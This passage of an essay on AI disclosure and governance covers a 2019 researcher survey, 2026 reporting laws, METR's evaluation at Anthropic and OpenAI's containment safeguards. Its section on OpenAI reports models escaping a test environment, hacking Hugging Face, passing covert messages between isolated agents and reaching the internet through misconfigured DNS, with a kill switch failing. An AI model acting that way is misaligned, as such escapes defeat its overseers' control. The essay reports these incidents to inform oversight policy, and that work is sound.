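| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.78 |
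| Chinese government | 0.38 | – |

Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the researchers most trusted organisations that had little part in building or managing AI, and it is easy to trust bodies that have not had to make unpopular decisions. Still, the ratings suggest that I. J. Good and Page Hedley were not unusual in wanting international bodies involved. OpenAI was the most trusted company on the list, but its average rating was halfway between "not too much trust" and "a fair amount". Its lead over DeepMind was small enough to be chance, because only about a hundred people rated each.

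Researchers also rated how openly people should share different parts of their work. A rating of 3 means sharing is encouraged, 4 means researchers need a very strong reason not to share, and 5 means they must share every time. The last column shows what OpenAI did with GPT-2 in February 2019.

| Part of the research | Average rating out of 5 | GPT-2 in February 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| General description of the methods | 4.81 | Published |
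| Results | 4.63 | Published |
| Detailed description of the methods | 4.52 | Partly published |
| Code | 3.74 | Code for generating text, but not for training |
| Training data | 3.54 | Withheld |
| Trained model | 3.46 | Smallest version only |

OpenAI mostly withheld what the respondents considered least essential to share. While 84% thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, only 22% thought the same of the trained model. The other 78% did not necessarily approve of OpenAI's decision, since the question did not mention GPT-2 or danger, and researchers may keep a model private for ordinary reasons, such as the cost of supporting it.

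A separate question asked whether institutions should practise "pre-publication review" of work that might do harm, much as Brundage and colleagues had suggested. The lead and senior authors would have to discuss the ethics of publishing for at least an hour, and the discussion would have to allow for changes to what they published. Of the respondents, 20% strongly agreed, 39% somewhat agreed and 33% disagreed. Someone could support this without wanting any outsider to hear about the work, since the authors could hold the whole discussion among themselves.

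The 59% majority may not hold for everyone contacted, because only 373 people, about 12% of the list, answered the question. If 45% of the rest of the list supported review, overall support would be about 47%. Zhang and colleagues compared respondents with a sample of those who did not reply and found no worrying bias overall, but the respondents were more often academics and had less influential publication records. Senior researchers in companies, who had more say over models like GPT-2, may have held different views.

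The survey shows that support for some restraint extended well beyond the small circle around OpenAI and DeepMind. It cannot show whether restraint works, because the respondents had no more evidence about the effects of delaying GPT-2 than anyone else. They could also agree to a principle without having to act on it, although the question did ask them to take researchers' time into account.

Comparisons between surveys need similar care. In 2016, 47% of researchers wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority, and by 2019 the figure was 68%. But the survey team changed its definition of safety research between the two surveys. The 2016 definition covered work aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than improving capabilities, while the 2019 definition included making systems "more robust" and "more trustworthy", goals that few engineers would oppose. Some of the increase may come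 from the new definition.

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the two conferences, went further than the review in the survey question. It required authors to describe how their work might affect society, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds after consulting ethics advisers. Unlike the authors in the survey's version, these advisers had no stake in publication. They could keep a paper out of the conference but not stop its authors from posting it online or a company from releasing the model.

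## Who is told about new AI capabilities in 2026, and who decides

The ethics advisers at NeurIPS in 2020 could judge only the papers that authors sent them. By 2026, laws required the developers of the most capable models to tell governments some things the developers might prefer to keep private. But legislators designed most of these requirements for accidents and product launches, and developers now do much of their most important work with models they have not released.

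### What governments have a right to know

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores, follows California's law closely after a late rewrite. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

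| Law | Status in December 2026 | Computing operations used in training | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | More than 10²⁶ | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
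| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10²⁵ | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The deadlines in the table apply to accidents, not to new abilities. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths or injuries resulting from the theft of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or from a loss of control. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true, and a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Under this definition, a developer whose model has gained an alarming ability but has not used it has no incident to report.

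An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how hard this definition can be to apply. OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked the AI model host Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese summary of OpenAI's documents, reports that the models wrote files to an internal service for software packages to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated, and that they also reached the internet through this service.

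None of these accounts mentions an injury, so California's definition would cover the breach only if the models had deceived OpenAI in the required way. That is arguable, because the models evaded a control but were also taking part in a test of their hacking. If the law applied and the 15 days ran from 5 July, when OpenAI began treating the problem as a security incident, OpenAI should have told California by 20 July. It published its detailed report on 26 August. The public cannot look up whether OpenAI told the state sooner, because California exempts these reports from its public records law. From 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary of the reports, without names.

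The EU's rules also fit this case poorly. Its voluntary code gives a developer five days to report a serious cyber-attack by its model, but the AI Act deals mainly with models on the market. The model that did most of the damage in July was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

California does require large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. This is the closest thing in American law to the periodic demonstrations for regulators that Altman proposed in 2015, but the developer writes the summary, and no official watches the model work. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company applies its own compliance rules to internal models only "in some cases", and for risks that come from models evading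 oversight.

A new capability by itself triggers few reporting duties. In California, a developer must publish a report on a new frontier model when it releases the model, and by then its staff may have been using it for months. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission earlier, within two weeks of passing the computing-power threshold or learning that it will. By 2023 Altman had come to favour something similar, writing in a blog post that year that major governments should have "insight about training runs" above a certain scale, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's CEO says governments should be aware of AI training* reported.

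Officials learn from such a notice that a big model is coming, but not what it can do. The Act lets the Commission find out more by evaluating a model itself and demanding access to it, including to its source code. On paper, these powers go well beyond the ones Altman asked for, since he had wanted to spare companies from disclosing their methods. The Commission could not use these powers until August 2026.

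To comply with the EU's rules, developers must also review their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, and revise them if further training changes what a model can do, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The second requirement depends on a model's capabilities rather than a fixed schedule, though the developer decides when it applies. If AI is improving twice as fast as it did until late 2025, as one outside study of Anthropic suggests, then AI now progresses as much in California's three-month interval as it did in six months then, and as much in the EU's six-month interval as it did in a year.

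### The White House accord

The US federal government has preferred agreements to laws. On 29 September 2026 it announced an executive order and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

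The accord came without dates. The administration's AI task force agreed some on 3 December with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, list them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical controls.
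- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened to Hugging Face, so the auditors could become useful quickly. But the pledges are voluntary, and as Stan pointed out, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the dated commitments requires a company to tell the government what its auditor finds, or to tell anyone that a model has gained a new ability.

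A company that hires its own auditor can also choose a lenient one. A law could set standards for auditors, and some states have considered requiring outside audits. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Bores accused OpenAI of lobbying to weaken or defeat such proposals in Massachusetts and elsewhere while OpenAI's own researchers were publicly asking for outside restraint.

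### What METR saw and what it could print

Anthropic has shown one group of outsiders far more than any law requires. In October 2026 it announced "employee-like access" for a six-member team from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. The team got company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic could not veto publication of the team's risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

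By then METR had spent two months at Anthropic, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the study, which ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

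METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI itself caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Readers can check only part of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR's best public evidence is a combined index of test scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR added other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4.

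METR kept two rights that DeepMind's ethics board apparently never had. It could tell the public that Anthropic had removed something, and it could say whether a conclusion depended on the removed material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing.

The redactions are a problem for Altman's 2015 idea that developers could show their capabilities and keep their methods secret. His idea works for a program that writes fake news, because anyone can judge the program by reading its output. But METR studied the ability to speed up AI research, which nobody can see in a single piece of output. The evidence for that ability includes how much computing power goes into each kind of training and how quickly internal models improve. A rival could use the same evidence to learn how Anthropic runs its research and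 how far ahead it is, so a developer cannot fully prove this capability without revealing some of its methods.

Anthropic and METR divided the information differently: METR saw nearly everything, and the public got the conclusion with some of the evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends this on the grounds that some information would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The public has to trust METR in place of the missing evidence, so the arrangement depends on METR being competent and willing to embarrass Anthropic.

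METR has so far been willing to criticize developers. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI-driven research. Among other things, METR thought Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions.

METR's access also showed that a company can tell the public less than it believes. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had boosted its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it would have given readers a different impression from the private version.

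The difference mattered because Anthropic had promised to treat a large enough acceleration as a warning. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models. Prospective investors had a legal right to be told about important risks, while the rest of the public was relying on METR for that information.

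Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions as necessary to get any report, but thought Congress should see the full version and backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. He also noted that the acceleration in progress became clear only when Anthropic's internal models were included. Someone who looked only at its public models could argue that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up. A government that learns about models when they go on sale would have missed the acceleration too.

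### Telling the people who are exposed

In 1949 Wiener wrote to the car workers' union to warn the people whom automation would hurt while they still had time to act. Software companies got a warning like this in April 2026. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic withheld it from the public and first gave it to organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The partners in this programme, called Project Glasswing, included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

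In 2018, Brundage and colleagues suggested both sharing with trusted recipients and having a provider keep the model, but they did not settle who would choose the recipients. Anthropic chose them for Mythos. A hospital or water company running old software got protection only if its suppliers were in the programme or received a fix from a participant.

Google was also one of Anthropic's main competitors. Google's engineers learned how good Mythos was, but they could use it to look for flaws without learning how Anthropic had trained it. Anthropic therefore took less of a risk than DeepMind had when it briefed Musk and Hoffman in 2015. Altman's separation of capabilities from methods worked here because outsiders can test hacking ability themselves, unlike research speed.

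Mathematical discoveries are harder to handle because nobody can repair a theorem. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on an internal Claude model's findings about lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. According to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, December 2026), one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. Anthropic published the attack method itself, which was less risky because the attack needs a quantum computer.

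Outside experts reviewed the work quickly. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (November 2026), a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break the two US standards people were most worried about. The panel expected the attack to improve but still advised everyone to keep moving to the new kind of encryption. Anthropic published on 30 November and the assessment is dated the same month, so at least some of the panel had probably seen the results beforehand. The review let Anthropic publish a frightening discovery together with an outside judgement of how serious it was.

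Officials were also dealing with unpublished discoveries. Britain's cyber agency told The Record that these were separate from the lattice results and concerned encryption already in use. In the same week, US officials urged organisations to change their encryption faster. At the meeting about the accord, the task force and the companies repeated that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", The Jerusalem Post reported. The public was told how to respond without being given the details that governments had received. Withholding those details is sensible if they would help attackers more than defenders, but the people whose messages are at risk have to trust officials' judgment about that.

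### OpenAI's safeguards and Altman's list

In 2015, Altman proposed safeguards that included isolated computers, a person's approval for each round of self-improvement, and outside review of some code. In 2026, his company adopted rules resembling the first two, after the behavior of its own models had shown why such rules might be needed.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's lifecycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI wrote that it could not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it now trains its frontier models offline. It uses three barriers to contain them: restricted permissions, virtual machines that separate the work from the underlying computers, and a network boundary around the whole cluster.

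OpenAI uses its strongest models to attack these barriers. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, lists what the models found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Altman had expected people to be the main weakness in any isolated system, but the models found technical flaws first.

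In September, an OpenAI agent working on a search task sent questions to an outside chatbot through a badly configured DNS service, which matches internet names to addresses. OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but nobody stopped the job for two and a half hours. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the kill switch failed. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

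According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company now has a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds and that also stops the output if the halt system fails. The 35 seconds start when someone decides to intervene. In September, most of the delay came between the alarm and the stop, and a faster switch shortens only the part of that delay the switch caused. It would not solve the problem Wiener described in 1960, of an operator who has an off switch but does not know when to use it.

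Altman never defined his checkpoint, but OpenAI has now defined several by naming models. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring in all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as one called Sol. The strictest rules cover Astra, which OpenAI thought might be able to carry out critical cyber-attacks. These instructions are clear to OpenAI's staff, but another company could not apply them without knowing how capable Sol is.

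In the same document, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitored. The race models of the 2010s had to rely on an assumed figure for the burden of safety work. OpenAI's estimate is based on actual use, although it leaves out the pauses, the rebuilding and the research that OpenAI postponed.

A model now undergoes a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before it goes to customers. This is less strict than Altman's rule about self-improvement, because a model can help to build its successor many times between the two reviews. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* comes closer to that rule by arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, but it treats full safety cases as a future goal.

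The isolation also ends before public release. Once a model passes the first review, OpenAI's staff use it for ordinary work, where it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and monitors all such use. Outsiders can see less of this stage than of the other two. Independent testers examine the most capable models before public release, but OpenAI did not commit to the outside review of its code that Altman had once proposed.

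OpenAI also decides for itself what to disclose. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios earlier in 2026 that the company had no formal policy on reporting serious incidents and that this was "the big issue", but it had adopted one by November. Any employee can propose that OpenAI publish an incident, and if staff disagree, an internal safety group decides. The board committee that inherited something like Altman's "second key" oversees the process. OpenAI investigates every failure of its safeguards, including harmless ones that fall outside California's definition of an incident. But it publishes an incident only when it judges that doing so is possible and appropriate.

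### Should outsiders know about internal systems?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, made the best-known case against secrecy in 2025. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guessed that the public usually heard about a frontier capability about three to nine months after it first existed. He expected this delay to grow as AI approached AGI, because company leaders would fear that disclosure would anger the public, spur rivals to move faster or lead the government to shut them down. He also expected that companies would need fewer people who could leak the news once AI was doing the research.

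Only a few dozen people would then check whether the world's most powerful AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to believe. Kokotajlo thought this group would probably trust AI systems that were not aligned. If the systems were aligned, the same few people would have unprecedented power and be strongly tempted to use it. He assumed a company would tell the president, because a president who already knew would treat a whistleblower as a traitor.

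Kokotajlo once believed, like Alexander, that openness would make a race worse. He changed his mind because he came to think that rivals were already moving nearly as fast as they could, and that China's government would find out about new capabilities anyway. He pointed out that the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

He proposed that once a model reached an agreed score, its developer publish the results of its best internal systems on every important test. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to the models the company was using internally, but he did not want companies to publish their models' weights. The company would also publish its argument that it was not endangering the public, and let its staff criticise the argument without asking permission. He admitted that bad actors would learn some things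 sooner, but expected 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to go into finding mistakes.

A commenter replied that publicity would not change who had the power, because the developers or the president would still choose the AI's goals, and no known method could combine everybody's wishes into such a decision. This is a good answer to the hope that disclosure would spread power widely. It does little to weaken Kokotajlo's argument about safety, because outsiders can find a flaw in a system without having any say over its goals.

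Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave a scientific reason for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argued that people were discussing auditors too soon, since nobody yet has a settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control. Accountants can audit a company's books in private because they agree on how books should look. AI evaluators have no comparable agreement, and they will find it hard to develop standards if each sees different evidence and none can publish it. On this view, the redactions in METR's report weaken its credibility and also keep other researchers from learning how to do the next assessment better.

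Security is the strongest objection to Kokotajlo's plan, particularly to giving ten thousand researchers access to models in development. These models may not have finished their safety training, as OpenAI noted in its October account, and some can hack. If even one researcher in a thousand were dishonest, ten dishonest people would have access to such a model. Outsiders can also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Monitoring would catch some of this, but the events of 2026 give no reason to assume it would catch everything in time.

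The objection is much weaker against test scores and safety arguments, which do not help anyone hack a hospital. The dispute over those is about competition. Kokotajlo's view implies that news of progress changes little, because rivals cannot go any faster. Anthropic evidently disagrees, since it removed METR's evidence for this reason. OpenAI's rush to work on the Navier–Stokes problem also suggests that laboratories respond to rumours of progress elsewhere, at least by changing what they work on. But redirecting a team is a smaller reaction than cutting corners on safety, and nobody has shown that news of progress has led a laboratory to cut corners.

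OpenAI has offered a small part of what Kokotajlo wanted. In a proposal by Altman and Brockman for limits that all developers would share, it said it would publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had changed over time, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Rivals could learn something about OpenAI's pace from the figures, which is the kind of information Anthropic withholds, but they could learn little about whether a model can design a virus or hack a bank.

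Telling a public body about new capabilities in confidence would meet most of the objections on both sides. Rivals would learn nothing, and officials could compare several laboratories, which no single company's auditor can do. But some of those officials would have to be independent of the president, or the information would stay within the small closed circle that Kokotajlo feared. A congressional committee with technical staff might qualify, and the European Commission might too if it uses its new powers.

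The table sets the main early proposals beside the nearest thing to them in December 2026.

| Early proposal | Nearest present equivalent | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1949: warn the people whom a technology will hurt | Early access to Claude Mythos for companies that maintain software | Anthropic chose the companies, and no law requires such a warning |
| Altman, 2015: companies periodically show regulators what their systems can do | California's three-monthly summaries on internal use; the European Commission's power to evaluate models | Californian officials read a summary by the developer, and the Commission's power is new |
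| Altman, 2015: isolated computers, human approval of self-improvement, outside code review | OpenAI's offline training and its reviews before wider use | Internal use is online, outsiders do not review the code, and OpenAI can change the rules |
| Altman, 2015: a "second key" for dangerous releases | The safety committee of OpenAI's foundation | The committee depends on what the company tells it |
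| DeepMind's founders, from 2014: outside members on a board that controls AGI | METR's access to Anthropic | METR can publish a warning but cannot stop anything |
| Bostrom, 2017: a trusted third party that follows progress at several laboratories | The auditors promised under the White House accord | Each company hires its own, and no auditor has to see them all |
| Hedley, 2017: a coalition of laboratories to avert an arms race | OpenAI's proposal for shared limits | The first limit and the test for passing it are undecided |
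| Clark, 2018: a government agency that measures AI progress | OpenAI's perplexity figures and METR's estimates | Developers still choose which measurements to release |
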